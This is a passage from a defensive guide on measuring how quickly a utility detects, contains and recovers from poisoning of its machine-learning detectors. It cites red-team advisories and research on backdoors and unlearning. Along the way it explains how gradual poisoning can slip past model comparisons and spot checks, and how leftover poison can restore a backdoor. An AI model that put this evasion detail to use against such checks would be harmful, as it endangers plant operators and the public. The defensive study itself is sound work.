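Staff can also run the current model and a frozen older one on the same readings. In the pumping-station example, the outlet pressure that the model could rebuild accurately fell from 5.0 to 4.2 bar over eight retrainings, in steps of 0.1. If an alert sounds when two models differ by more than 0.3 bar, comparing each model with the previous one will never trigger it, but comparing each with the original will trigger it after the fourth retraining, when the gap reaches 0.4 bar.

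This comparison fails if the frozen model was trained on poisoned data, or if the new model contains a backdoor whose trigger doesn't appear in the readings. It can also fail when staff update the reference. If they replace the frozen model every three months, an attacker who shifts the limit by 0.2 bar a quarter will pass every comparison and still move it by 0.8 bar in a year. Keeping one very old model as a second reference would prevent this, but it will increasingly disagree with the current one for reasons unrelated to poisoning.

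Disagreements caused by ordinary drift are false alarms. If 5% of comparisons raise a false alarm, a weekly comparison produces two or three a year and a nightly comparison about 18. The record checks produce far more, but each false alarm from a comparison may take a skilled engineer a day to investigate. If retraining stops until the engineer has decided, the detector also becomes more out of date as the plant changes.

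#### Physical and human cross-checks

The last check is to measure the plant in a way the attacker doesn't control. For the tank, an employee can lower a measuring tape to the water and compare the result with the sensor's reading.

But the employee has to measure the tank while the attacker is falsifying the level. Suppose the attacker does this 10% of the time and the employee visits once a week at a random hour. Over 60 days, eight visits have a 1 − 0.9⁸ = 57% chance of catching at least one false reading. Daily visits raise this to 99.8%. If the employee always visits at ten in the morning and the attacker works only at night, the chance is zero. Tape measurements also have some error, so they can't reveal a falsification of one centimetre if two people measuring the same tank often differ by two.

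Staff can run a cheaper check from the office by comparing changes in the level reading with the metered flow in and out. If 4,000 cubic metres enter the tank each day, a 1% error in the inflow meter is 40 cubic metres, or 10 centimetres of water in a tank with a floor area of 400 square metres. The check would therefore miss a level reading that drifts by less than 10 centimetres a day. It also cannot detect a false offset once the offset is constant, because the reading then rises and falls by the correct amounts.

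Most of the time spent on manual checks goes to the visits, which staff have to make whether or not anything is wrong. At an hour each, weekly visits take eight hours in 60 days and daily visits take 60 hours. False alarms take less time, since a second measurement usually settles whether someone misread the tape. This makes a physical check a good way to confirm an alert from elsewhere. In the March example, the model comparison raised the suspicion, and an engineer with a tape could have settled it the same afternoon instead of two days later.

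A language-model assistant that answers from stored documents needs a different mix of checks because it has no retraining stage to inspect. Staff can review edits to the documents and regularly ask the assistant a fixed set of questions with known answers, but this questioning will miss changes to a manual that none of the questions cover. Most false alarms will come from legitimate revisions, which someone has to check against the supplier's original.

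### Counting the runs that nobody detected

Suppose the utility carries out ten 30-day runs. Staff detect six, on days 2, 3, 5, 9, 14 and 21, and miss the other four. Those four runs are censored, because their detection times are known only to exceed 30 days.

The mean detection time for the six detected runs is 9 days. This figure is accurate but misleading because it leaves out the worst results, the four missed runs. The mean can also rise when detection improves. If the utility adds a check that catches the four missed runs on day 28, the mean rises from 9 to 16.6 days, even though staff now detect every run.

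The median over all ten runs is 14 days, the first day by which staff had detected half of them. It doesn't depend on how long the undetected runs would have lasted. A spreadsheet may give 17.5 days because it averages the fifth and sixth values, so the utility should say which rule it used. If staff had missed six of the ten runs, the utility could report only that the median exceeded 30 days.

Counting each of the four undetected runs as 30 days gives a mean of 17.4 days, which is the average time the poison went unnoticed within the 30-day window. The mean detection time is at least that long, because the four runs might have continued undetected for months.

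#### Survival curves

A survival curve shows all of this at once. Medical researchers use it to plot the share of patients still alive at each point in a trial. Here, it plots the share of runs still undetected.

| From day | Runs still undetected | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 9 | 90% |
| 3 | 8 | 80% |
| 5 | 7 | 70% |
| 9 | 6 | 60% |
| 14 | 5 | 50% |
| 21 | 4 | 40% |
| 30 (end) | 4 | 40% |

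The curve ends at 40%, so a reader can't overlook the missed runs. It also shows the share of runs still undetected at any deadline. If poisoning becomes dangerous after six days, the relevant figure is 70%, because staff had detected only three of the ten runs by then.

Runs don't always end on the same day. Suppose a server failure stopped one of the undetected runs on day 10. Leaving it out would waste ten days of evidence, and counting it as undetected until day 30 would assume something that nobody observed. The Kaplan–Meier method, the standard way to draw these curves, uses the run for as long as it lasted. On each day with a detection, it multiplies the current share by

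1 − d / n

where d is the number of runs detected that day and n is the number still going and undetected just before. Six runs remain after day 9, and five after the server failure. The detection on day 14 lowers the share to 0.6 × (1 − 1/5) = 48%, and the one on day 21 lowers it to 0.48 × (1 − 1/4) = 36%.

The method assumes that runs stop early for reasons unrelated to how close staff were to detecting them. A server failure probably meets that condition. If the control team ended a run because an engineer had begun asking awkward questions, the assumption would fail and the curve would make detection look slower than it was.

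#### How much ten or twenty runs can prove

Six detections in ten runs suggest a detection rate of 60%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 26% to 88%. If the true rate were 26%, staff would detect the attack in six or more runs only about 2.5% of the time. If it were 88%, they would detect it in six or fewer about as rarely. The utility therefore can't tell from ten runs whether it catches most attacks or misses most of them. With 60 detections in 100 runs, the interval would narrow to about 50% to 70%.

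A perfect score also leaves the true miss rate uncertain. If staff miss a share p of attacks, the chance that they catch 20 in a row is (1 − p)²⁰. At a miss rate of 14%, this is still about 5%. After 20 runs without a miss, the utility can say with 95% confidence only that it misses fewer than about 14% of such attacks. The stricter two-sided rule used for the interval of 26 to 88% would put the limit at 17%. Dividing three by the number of runs gives a quick approximation of the 14% limit, in this case 15%. To bring that limit below 5%, the utility would need 59 runs without a miss.

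No utility will put its staff through 59 exercises of 30 days each, but it can run poisoned data through its automated checks hundreds of times and measure how long the first alert takes. A few exercises with staff can then measure how long they take to confirm an alert. With so few exercises, the confirmation times will remain uncertain, and staff who caught the first attack will probably look for the same signs in the next. The calculations above assume that every run is independent, but ten runs with the same three engineers may provide less information than ten with different teams. The calculations also apply only to the type of poisoning tested.

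### What CISA found in conventional attacks

There are no comparable published figures for how quickly infrastructure staff detect poisoning. The closest evidence comes from conventional red-team exercises. On 25 August 2026, CISA published advisory AA26-237A, "A Tale of Two SOCs", on two assessments it had run at the same time with similar methods. A SOC (security operations centre) is the team that monitors an organisation for attacks and responds to them. According to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026), the two organisations that volunteered were Organisation A, in the government services and facilities sector, and Organisation B, in the water and wastewater sector.

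At Organisation A, the red team found a web application that still had its default passwords and used it to send deceptive emails from an internal address, gaining access to four workstations. The team then took control of the Windows network and reached three sensitive business systems and the organisation's cloud accounts. It also read the security staff's email to check whether they had noticed. They had not, and Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, reports that the organisation learned of the attack only when CISA told it.

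The monitoring software raised low- and medium-severity alerts about the red team, but Organisation A's analysts didn't act on them. Thousands of false alarms from ordinary business activity, many with a higher severity, had buried the real ones. Analysts did examine one alert that the red team had triggered on a server, but they closed it as a false alarm because they couldn't work out who owned the server or what it did. The organisation had several security teams whose tools did not share information. Its analysts had no written procedure for escalating problems and little authority to act on their own.

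At Organisation B, three employees clicked on a malicious link. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) reports that the security team received a medium-severity alert that a program had loaded an unexpected file. Starks (2026) reports in *Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt simulated* that staff isolated the three workstations in 2, 10 and 20 minutes. They then investigated with engineers, and wiped and reinstalled the machines before returning them to their users.

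CISA still wanted to test the defences further inside, so people at Organisation B who knew about the exercise gave the red team access to an ordinary computer, as if nobody had caught the first attack. From there, the team took over the Windows network and gained access to every employee's email. Paganini notes that Organisation B's monitoring flagged suspicious activity in the cloud, but only after the red team was in. The team also reached a computer that connected to the plant's control network, but defenders isolated it, and the team did not enter the control systems.

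WaterISAC's *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), a summary by the water sector's information-sharing body, credits the utility's success to knowing what normal activity looks like and letting defenders act quickly, rather than to a bigger budget. Two organisations are too few to prove this, but the failures at Organisation A fit the explanation. Those failures would probably matter at least as much in a poisoning attack. An analyst who gets an alert about a retrained tank detector has to know who owns the detector and who may stop the nightly retraining. Otherwise the analyst may close the alert, as happened with the server.

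Organisation A also shows why an exercise has to record the first alert and confirmed detection separately. Its run counts as a detection if the measure is the first alert, but as censored if the measure is confirmation.

Other CISA tests ended the same way. CISA (2023) assessed an organisation that it described as having a mature cyber posture, and defenders never detected the red team, even when the team tried to provoke a response. In the SILENTSHIELD assessment, the red team revealed itself after five months. Across these four organisations, the average detection time would be about 11 minutes if it counted only the intrusions that defenders caught at the start, even though three of the four never caught the red team. CISA has published too few such reports to show how common either outcome is.

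### Why minutes are the wrong target for slow poisoning

Organisation B's staff could respond within minutes because a malicious program had done something unusual as soon as it ran. A slowly poisoned dataset may never produce such an event, because each false record looks ordinary and the problem is visible only across many of them. The reported times also end at isolation, so they cover containment as well as detection.

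A simple calculation shows how long this can take. Suppose the utility compares its level sensor once a day with an independent estimate. On honest days, the differences average zero but vary with a standard deviation σ of 6 centimetres. An attacker then makes the sensor read low by a constant amount δ. After n days, chance alone makes the average difference vary with a standard deviation of σ/√n. If the utility raises an alert when the average reaches k of these standard deviations, it can expect to wait about

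n = (kσ / δ)² days

With k = 3, a false offset of 18 centimetres takes one day to detect, one of 6 centimetres takes nine days, and one of 2 centimetres takes 81. Halving the offset makes detection take four times as long. Lowering k to 2 would cut the 81 days to 36, but it would raise the chance of a false alarm in each test from about 0.3% to 5%. The formula assumes that ordinary sensor error on one day is independent of the error on the next. Real sensors often read slightly high or low for weeks, which would make detection take longer.

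Some delays come from the schedule. A weekly comparison, however good, can't detect anything between runs. If an attack needs several nightly retrainings to take effect, a comparison on the first morning may correctly show almost no change in the model.

An attacker who uses smaller falsifications also has to wait longer for the detector to accept a dangerous reading. For each size of falsification, the utility should therefore compare its detection time with the time the simulated attack takes to succeed. If an offset of 2 centimetres takes 100 days to delay the tank's alarm beyond 20 minutes, a check that finds it in 81 days is just fast enough. A check that takes nine days to find an offset of 6 centimetres is too slow if that offset causes the same delay in six days.

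## Measuring containment and recovery

In the exercise, staff at the fictional water utility confirmed the data corruption at 10:00 on 21 March. False readings were still arriving, and the tank detector was due to retrain at 03:00 the next morning.

### Containing the poison

The control team's log shows what staff did on the parallel copy in the six hours from confirmation to containment.

| Time | Action |
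|---|---|
| 10:10 | Switch off the nightly retraining |
| 10:15 | Stop the automatic deletion of old snapshots, and copy the poisoned model and data as evidence |
| 10:40 | Block the level sensor's readings from the training data |
| 11:30 | Replace the poisoned detector with an older model |
| 15:20 | Find a second model that learned from the same readings |
| 16:00 | Replace the second model with a fixed pumping schedule |

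Stopping retraining takes minutes, and a detector can usually go a few days without an update. The pause keeps another day of false readings out of the model, but the poisoned version stays in service until staff replace it.

Backup systems often delete old copies on a schedule. The utility's last clean snapshot dates from 03:00 on 1 March, six hours before the first false reading. A system that kept snapshots for 20 days would have deleted it at 03:00 on 21 March, after the first alert on 19 March but seven hours before staff confirmed the corruption. Operators should therefore stop deletion at the first alert, because if the alarm is false, keeping the old copies takes up only some disk space.

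Blocking a source is more complicated in a plant than in an office. Staff can stop using a level sensor's readings as training data straight away, but the pump controller uses the same readings, so a process engineer has to decide how to run the pump without them. For an office assistant that answers from stored documents, staff would remove the suspect folder or outside feed from the search index.

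Staff also need a replacement for the poisoned model. They may not yet know when the poisoning began, so the safest choice is a model from well before any plausible start date, perhaps from January. The older model will probably raise more false alarms because demand has changed since then.

If staff don't trust any earlier model, a simple rule may be enough. Suppose an employee measures the tank with a tape and finds room for 300 cubic metres. A pump moving 200 cubic metres an hour would fill it in 90 minutes, so a timer stops the pump after 60. This rule needs no level sensor, but someone has to measure the tank again before each filling. Full manual operation takes even more staff time. Operators should already have a procedure for it, since under the December 2025 guidance every process that uses AI should have a fallback.

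The search for other affected models took longest. The utility had no list of the models that used the level readings, so staff searched for almost four hours before they found one, a demand forecast that schedules the pumps. A record of the datasets each model uses could have cut the search to minutes.

### When the containment clock stops

The control team should stop the clock only when it has evidence that the poisoned model no longer influences operations and that no more poisoned data is coming in. An engineer's message that the older model is running isn't enough. The model file in service should have the same checksum as the approved replacement, and the logs should show that no alarm, schedule or report still uses the poisoned model's output. The training log should show no new records from the blocked sensor. In an exercise, testers can keep sending false readings after the block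 and check that none get through.

This evidence has to cover every affected model. If the utility had counted the incident as contained at 11:30, it would have reported a time of 90 minutes while its pumps were still running on a schedule based on a corrupted forecast. In a real incident, staff may find another affected model a week later. They should then correct the time to contain, even if they have already reported it.

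A model can also influence operations after staff switch it off. For example, if a predictive maintenance model led a planner to postpone a bearing inspection, the bearing keeps wearing until someone reconsiders that decision. Timing should continue until staff have reviewed every open work order that relied on the model.

### The Coalition for Secure AI's playbook

The Coalition for Secure AI, a project of the standards body OASIS, covers many of these steps in general terms in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025). The framework tells defenders to take forensic copies of models and databases before containing an incident, roll back to a secure version of the model, and try to reproduce the attack before returning the system to service. Copying a small detector takes seconds, so doing it first barely delays containment. If a tank is about to overflow, though, staff should stop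 the pump before copying anything.

The framework includes a sample playbook for poisoned training data, in a format that security software can read and partly run. In the first of its two actions, a program scans the dataset for unusual labels and shifts in the data. In the second, a person reviews the scores and confirms how likely poisoning is. The playbook then ends, whatever the person concludes, with no step for stopping retraining, replacing the model or restoring a clean one.

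The Coalition labels this a detection playbook, so the omission is partly deliberate. But the framework says elsewhere that every playbook should include containment and recovery. The sample playbook for an AI agent with a poisoned memory includes both, with steps to isolate the agent's session, alert the response team and remove the false memories. An operator could adapt that playbook for a maintenance assistant.

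The framework lacks several things that physical plants need. It covers language models, retrieval systems and agents, so its specific containment measures include resetting a model's memory and disabling an agent's tools. It has no equivalent measures for a detector that learns from sensors. The suggested response team has AI engineers, data scientists, security analysts and lawyers, but nobody who runs the equipment. In the sample table of responsibilities, an AI engineer takes a model offline, the incident commander is accountable for the decision and the legal team advises. At a waterworks, the shift supervisor also needs a say in that decision, because switching off a detector removes a protection that the shift relies on.

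The framework also puts starting an alternative system in the recovery phase, but a plant needs that system during containment, ideally before the model goes offline. The utility could keep the scan and the review at the start of its own playbook, then add the steps in the log above, the names of the people who may order each step, and a procedure for running the pumps by hand.

### Restoring a clean snapshot

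After containment, staff can restore a clean snapshot, retrain on cleaned data, or use unlearning, which alters the existing model to remove the influence of the bad records.

Restoring a snapshot is usually fastest, because the model already exists. The restored model will be somewhat out of date, so engineers may want to retrain it later using trusted readings collected since the snapshot. If staff date the first false reading too late, they may choose a snapshot that was already poisoned. An earlier snapshot is safer, but the model will be even more out of date.

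Staff can restore only what the backup system has kept. They detected the poisoning in six of the ten 30-day runs, on days 2, 3, 5, 9, 14 and 21. If the utility stops deleting snapshots once staff detect the poisoning, keeping them for 10 days leaves a clean one to restore in the four runs where detection came by day 9, and keeping them for 30 days leaves one in all six.

These figures assume that someone stops the deletion of snapshots. With a 10-day limit, staff have only one day to do so in the run detected on day 9. If they let deletion continue while they spend two days working out when the poisoning began, they lose that run's clean snapshot, and rollback is possible in only three runs.

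The four missed runs suggest that even 30 days is too short a time to keep snapshots. Staff would have detected them at some unknown point after day 30, by which time a 30-day limit would have removed the last clean copy. A gradual attack on a detector that retrains monthly could take most of a year, so operators may need to keep snapshots for at least that long.

Nightly snapshots take little storage for a small detector. Sixty days of one-minute readings from 51 signals come to about 4.4 million numbers, or 35 megabytes at eight bytes each. A year of nightly copies would take about 13 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. A language model with 13 billion parameters needs about 26 gigabytes for a single copy at two bytes per parameter, so an operator might keep only the versions it has put into service. At least one set of snapshots should be offline, where an intruder cannot delete it.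 Staff should also practise restoring one, because a backup may be unreadable.

### Retraining on cleaned data

If there is no usable snapshot, staff can remove the false records and train a new model from scratch. This works well when they find all the poison, but they often miss some.

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, tested what happens when some poison remains in the training data. In one test, they added a small white pattern to a corner of 1% of the training images and changed those images' labels. The model learned to give the same wrong answer for any image with that pattern. Retraining from scratch did not remove the harm, even after the researchers had deleted 80% of the altered images. In a set of 50,000 images, that would leave 100 altered ones, or about 0.2% of the data. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, also report that leftover poison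 puts the trigger back into the new model.

Unlike the image researchers, engineers at a waterworks know which sensor gave false readings and roughly when they began, so they can discard every level reading since 1 March without having to identify the false ones. This removes about 20 of the 60 days of training data, and much of the discarded data may be genuine. Engineers can replace it with 20 earlier days from the historian, but the new detector will then have less data on recent demand.

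Discarding a whole period is harder when someone has altered labels in a maintenance archive. The changes could be anywhere in several years of records, and discarding all those records might remove every example of a rare fault. Staff would have to compare the labels with original work orders or invoices, and should expect to miss some of the changes.

Training a small detector takes minutes, as in the Ozbek benchmark, so it is seldom the slow part of recovery. In the March exercise, staff spent most of the 114-hour recovery working out when the poisoning began and watching the new model run alongside the old one.

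### Unlearning

Much of the research on unlearning aims to let companies honour requests to delete personal data without retraining a large model each time. Removing the effects of poisoned data has turned out to be harder, although the two tasks look similar.

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods under generous conditions in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024). Each method received a complete list of the poisoned records, which a real operator would rarely have, and up to 10% of the computing power used for the original training. They poisoned 1.5 to 2.5% of an image classifier's training data and also tested a small language model that judged film reviews. No method removed every type of poison, and none consistently matched retraining.

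In one experiment, the poison was meant to lower the image classifier's overall accuracy. With 2.5% of the data poisoned, accuracy was 69.6%. Continuing to train on the remaining clean data raised it to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% from retraining. Continuing to train only the last layers lowered accuracy from 69.6% to 63.8%. Two other methods reduced the model to random guessing.

Continued training typically failed against poison aimed at particular images, although it looks like a good remedy in that experiment. The model's overall accuracy stayed high while the targeted errors remained. An operator that checked only overall accuracy would have put a poisoned model back in service.

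A standard audit for unlearning was also misleading. It checks whether someone can tell from a model's behaviour that a record was in its training data, and most methods did well on it. The researchers then used a more sensitive test, measuring whether the model still carried traces of random noise they had hidden in some training records. None of the methods had removed the traces completely.

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons why attempts to remove poison from a model may fail, and they checked both on simpler models. First, removing poison requires a larger change to the model than removing the same number of ordinary records, so a method with limited computing time may not change the model enough. Second, training on clean data hardly moves the model in the direction needed, so more clean data may not help.

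How soon a poisoned detector corrects itself once the readings are genuine again may depend on how it is retrained. If the utility trains its detector from scratch each night on the last 60 days of data, the false readings will drop out 60 days after they are blocked. If each new model starts from the previous one, some of their influence could last much longer. Nobody has tested this on the utility's kind of detector, but the possibility is a reason to record which method the training program uses.

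#### Newer results

Later work has improved on these results without overturning them. *Position* (2026), a paper on the misuse of the term "machine unlearning", still cites the failures and recommends using poisoning as a test because doing so shows how a model behaves, as well as whether it repeats a deleted record.

In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) poisoned the training data of language models that summarise text so that, for example, summaries reversed a document's tone or changed its facts. Their method estimates how strongly each training record influenced the model, then checks the most influential fifth for suspicious content. It removes the influence of the flagged records by training the model in reverse, in small steps, so that it becomes worse at reproducing them. The process stops if the quality of ordinary summaries drops below 95% of its original score.

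With 10% of the data poisoned, the method removed the bad behaviour in an average of 85.3% of cases across nine models and six datasets, and ordinary summaries hardly got worse. Reverse training had left Pawelczyk and colleagues' image classifier guessing at random, so the small steps and the stopping rule may have helped here, although the attacks also differed.

Thota and Nilizadeh score retraining at 100% for every type of attack. But their detector had missed roughly one poisoned record in ten, and Goel and colleagues' results suggest that leaving that share in the training data can do harm. The 100% may therefore be more of a reference point than a measured result.

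The method also saved no time in the main comparison. Unlearning took 14 minutes and estimating the influence of the records took another 14, while retraining took 18. For larger models, the estimate takes about three hours but is needed only once. Each round of unlearning then takes about eight minutes, while each retraining takes several hours, so the method would save time mostly over repeated rounds. An operator that fine-tunes a large assistant on its own manuals might benefit, but the operator of the tank detector would not.

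In *PDLRecover*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied a model that many participants train together by exchanging updates, as power companies might do to build a shared fault detector. They simulated 200 participants, of whom 10 to 60 were malicious and planted a backdoor. Their method excludes the malicious participants, then uses saved records of past training to estimate what the honest ones would have contributed. It calculates those contributions exactly only at the beginning, at the end and every 30 rounds in between.

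The recovered models were 93.2 to 93.9% accurate on two image datasets and one set of smartphone motion readings, compared with 94.6 to 95.4% for models retrained without the malicious participants. Recovery took about a third less time than retraining, or 875 seconds instead of 1,235 in one test on motion data. Saving six minutes would make little difference to a recovery that takes days, but the method could save more time on a much larger shared model.

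Li and colleagues report accuracy but not whether the backdoor still worked, which is the gap that the earlier study exposed. Their mathematical bound on the difference from retraining also assumes that someone has identified every malicious participant. The method needs a saved training history, so the power companies would have to start keeping one before an attack.

#### When unlearning may do better than retraining

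The case for unlearning over retraining is strongest when staff have found only a small part of the poisoned data. Retraining leaves the undetected records in the data, whereas some unlearning methods use the known examples to find and weaken the behaviour the model learned from all the poisoned records. Goel and colleagues found that one such method removed the white-pattern backdoor when they had identified only 10% of the altered images. It failed completely when they had swapped labels between two classes, and it noticeably reduced accuracy on ordinary images. Schoepf and Foster's improved version cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

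*A Cognac Shot To Forget Bad Memories* (Kolipaka, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for removing the effects of bad records from models that learn from networks of connected items. The method needed only 5% of the bad records to be identified. It did better than retraining without those known records and was eight times as efficient. A model of a pipe network could have a similar structure, but the paper does not show that the method would work on one.

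An operator that bought its model may have no training data. *Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a small set of new examples that show the suspected corruption. It reports that the method nearly eliminated backdoors with little damage to normal performance. However, the operator must already know roughly what the trigger looks like, and it usually doesn't. The method would be most useful after a supplier has announced the trigger but before it has delivered a clean model.

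The utility has little reason to use any of these methods on its tank detector, which it can restore or retrain in minutes. For a large model from a supplier, unlearning could be a stopgap while the supplier retrains it.

### When a model counts as recovered

Recovery time should run until a model in service has passed both a clean test and the test that exposed the poisoning. Goel and colleagues use a similar pair of measures, one for the cases the manipulation affected and one for everything else.

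For the tank detector, the clean test could require an F1 score within 0.01 of the clean baseline on recent trusted data. The exposing test could insert the false low reading at 20 different times of day and require an alarm within 20 minutes each time. Both tests are needed because a model that still accepts the false reading may pass the clean test, and one that sounds the alarm constantly will pass the exposing test. Because automated tests are easy to repeat, the utility should run many more than 20 insertions, with falsifications both larger and smaller than the original. Otherwise it may learn only that the detector catches one particular false reading.

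Partial cleaning can also make things worse. *Hidden Poison* describes attacks in which removing only some of the planted records sets off the harm, so staff should repeat both tests after every round of cleaning.

Staff should measure recovery time until the model that passed is in use. In the March exercise, a new detector might have passed both tests on 24 March and then gone unused for two days until a manager approved it. Staff should include those two days in the total but log them separately, because better training software would not shorten them.

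### Measuring the service lost

Times alone don't show how badly the plant performed while it waited. Service loss combines the two. On a graph of performance over time, it is the area between the line for the clean model and the line for what the plant actually had. If performance is steady within each period, the calculation is

service loss = the sum of (days × (1 − p))

where p is performance as a share of the clean model's. Ten days at 50% and five days with no service at all both lose five full-service days.

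Two of the ten runs show why this helps. In one, staff detected the poisoning on day 14 and recovered in five days by restoring a snapshot. In the other, they detected it on day 5, but the snapshot was unreadable, so they took 15 days to clean the data and retrain. Suppose the poisoned model performs at 60% of the clean level, the fallback performs at 80%, and containment is immediate.

| | Detected on day 14 | Detected on day 5 |
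|---|---|---|
| Days at 60% | 14 | 5 |
| Days at 80% | 5 | 15 |
| Total days below normal | 19 | 20 |
| Full-service days lost | 5.6 + 1.0 = 6.6 | 2.0 + 3.0 = 5.0 |

The run detected on day 14 recovers in a third of the time and returns to normal a day sooner, yet it loses more service. Ranking by time to detect gives the correct order for these two runs, but it wouldn't always. If the run detected on day 5 had taken 24 days to recover instead of 15, it would have lost 6.8 full-service days, more than the run detected on day 14.

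Operators lose 0.4 of a full-service day for each day they run the poisoned model and 0.2 for each day on the fallback, so detecting the poisoning one day sooner saves as much service as recovering two days faster. A better fallback helps most when recovery is slow. Raising it from 80 to 90% of full service would save 1.5 full-service days in the run with the 15-day recovery, but only 0.5 in the other.

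Undetected runs have no containment or recovery times, so averages of those times leave them out, but average service loss can include them. At 60% performance, each of the four missed runs lost 12 full-service days by day 30 and would have kept losing service. If the other four detected runs also took five days to recover, the six detected runs lost an average of 4.9 full-service days, and the average for all ten is at least 7.8. These figures assume that performance drops to 60% on the first day. Gradual poisoning would start with a smaller loss, which testers can measure by running the clean and poisoned models side by side.

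Service loss seriously understates the danger when poisoning affects only one rare case. Suppose that on 10 March the tank detector stops catching the false low reading but otherwise performs normally. Its general service loss would be almost zero, even though the tank could overflow on any day until containment on 21 March. The utility should therefore calculate a second loss from the test that exposed the poisoning, and keep the two figures separate because averaging them would hide the larger one. If the detector missed every such reading for those eleven and a half days, the second loss would be 11.5 full-service days.

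### How long ordinary incidents take

Survey figures on recovery are available for ordinary cyber incidents in OT, but there are no comparable figures for poisoning. The *2025 State of ICS/OT Security Survey* from SANS, a security training organisation, found that 22% of organisations had had an incident in the previous year. Of those incidents, 40% disrupted operations. Staff detected nearly half within 24 hours and contained 60% within 48 hours, although SANS's summary gives the containment figure as 55%. Almost one in five took more than a month to remediate.

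Dragos' *SANS State of OT Security 2025*, a sponsor's summary of the SANS survey, reports that 22% of incidents took two to seven days to remediate fully. According to SANS, remediation took more than a year in a few cases.

These percentages are based on few cases. SANS surveyed a little over 330 professionals, and 22% of them is about 73. If each of those 73 reported one incident, the group that took more than a month would contain about 14 incidents. Respondents also can't report incidents they never noticed, so the detection figures have the same flaw as an average that leaves out missed runs.

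SANS attributes the slow recoveries largely to the physical nature of plants. Staff can't wipe and restart a substation or a production line as they would an office computer. They have to check the state of each device and the process it controls, and coordinate with the people responsible for safety.

The comparison with these figures favors the utility, which took six hours to contain the simulated attack and just under five days to recover, because its exercise took place on a copy. Nobody had to replace a tampered sensor, check the pump controller or convince a shift supervisor that the tank was safe to fill. Restoring a model can be faster than restoring a plant because a model is only a file. After a real attack through a sensor, the utility would have to restore both, and could use the survey figures as a rough guide to how long the physical work would take. It could also include that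 work in its next exercise by having a technician replace a spare sensor on a test bench and adding the time this takes to the schedule.

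## Reporting to managers, suppliers and regulators

The water utility's exercises have produced timestamps, test scores and a list of things that went wrong. The head of the control team now has to turn these into a report that managers will act on, and decide what the detector's supplier and the regulator need to know.

### What the internal report contains

A good report lets someone who wasn't there repeat the exercise and dispute its conclusions. The utility's report on its ten runs and the March exercise could include the following.

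| Item | What to record | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | The harm, in numbers | A false low reading keeps the pump running, and the tank overflows after 30 minutes |
| Attacker | Access and knowledge | Controls one level sensor, knows the retraining schedule, cannot reach the historian |
| System version | Model, data and settings, with checksums | Detector trained at 03:00 on 1 March, retrained nightly on 60 days of readings |
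| Runs | Started, detected, undetected | 10 started, 6 detected, 4 undetected after 30 days |
| Time to detect | Median of all runs | 14 days |
| Time to contain | From confirmation to containment | 6 hours in March |
| Time to recover | From containment to a verified model in service | 4 days 18 hours in March |
| False alarms | Number and staff time | 2, at about a day each |
| Service loss | Average of all runs | At least 7.8 full-service days |
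| Limits | What the exercise could not show | One tank, one kind of poison, staff who knew about the copy |
| Fixes | Owner, closing date, retest date | Register of models and their data, head of data engineering, 30 June, retest in September |

Report writers are most likely to leave out the attacker's assumptions and the system version, because both look like technical detail. But Kravchik and colleagues hid several attacks at one alarm threshold and failed at half that threshold, so a result without the threshold is of little use to an engineer. By the time managers read the report, the utility's nightly job will also have replaced the detector dozens of times, and the result applies to the current version only if the settings and data are still similar.

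To report its fixes, the utility can follow a format used in banking. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Remediation Plan Guidance* (2025) requires a tested firm to list, for every weakness, the root cause, the proposed remedy and its priority, the expected completion date, the staff responsible and the risk of doing nothing. Where relevant, the firm also describes the risk of the remedy. One manager is responsible for the whole plan. The firm must fix both the weakness and its cause. For example, if testers find an unpatched server, the firm patches it and improves its patching routine.

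In March, the utility's staff spent almost four hours looking for a second affected model. Listing the models that use that sensor would fix the problem for only one tank. The root cause is that engineers can train a model without telling anyone what data it uses, so the better fix is training software that won't run until someone has registered the dataset.

The ECB's guidance lets a firm leave a weakness alone if the risk is acceptable or if the remedy would cost far more than it is worth, provided the firm justifies the decision. The utility might reasonably decline to buy a second level sensor if a mechanical float switch already stops the pump. The guidance does not list a retest among the plan's required contents. This is a gap, because the plan's closing date shows when someone expects to finish the work, but only a retest shows whether it helped. For the register, the retest could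 require staff to find every affected model within 30 minutes.

### One result for three readers

The board, the shift operators and the model engineers have different decisions to make. Sending all three the full report would give the board and the operators more detail than they need, and would give far too many people a working description of the attack.

The board has to decide whether to spend money or change a policy, so its version of the report can fit on one page. In four of ten runs, staff did not notice within 30 days that someone had corrupted the tank's alarm. They noticed within the six days before the corruption became dangerous in only three runs. Undetected corruption could flood homes. With ten runs, the true rate of detection within 30 days could plausibly be from 26% to 88%. The operations manager proposes that no retrained detector go into service until an engineer has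 compared it with an older one, which the board can approve or refuse.

Operators on a night shift need instructions, so their version of the report leaves out medians and confidence intervals, which would distract them. It tells them that a silent detector does not prove the tank has room, that they should measure the tank by hand if the level reading and the flow meters disagree, and that they may stop the pump without asking anyone. It also gives a telephone number.

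Model engineers need everything required to reproduce the runs, including the seeds, the poisoning budgets, the residuals and the program that generated the poison. The control team should restrict access to this version of the report because an attacker could use it.

For banks, the ECB's *TIBER-EU Test Summary Report Guidance* (2025) similarly describes an overview for senior management and authorities that leaves out technical detail about weaknesses. The overview must still cover the root causes of successful attacks, any help the testers received, the defenders' views and the controls that the testers could not get past.

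Whoever shortens a report can soften its findings. "Staff detected most of the attacks" is true if they detected the attack in six runs out of ten, and a busy director could take it as good news. All three versions should therefore state how many runs there were and how many went undetected, and the head of the control team should approve the versions together.

### Incentives that distort the report

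The people who run an exercise are often accountable for its result, and they can improve the result without improving the defences, most simply by choosing an easy scenario. The utility's daily check of the level sensor detects a false offset of 18 centimetres in about a day but takes 81 days to detect one of 2 centimetres, and a manager can honestly report either detection time.

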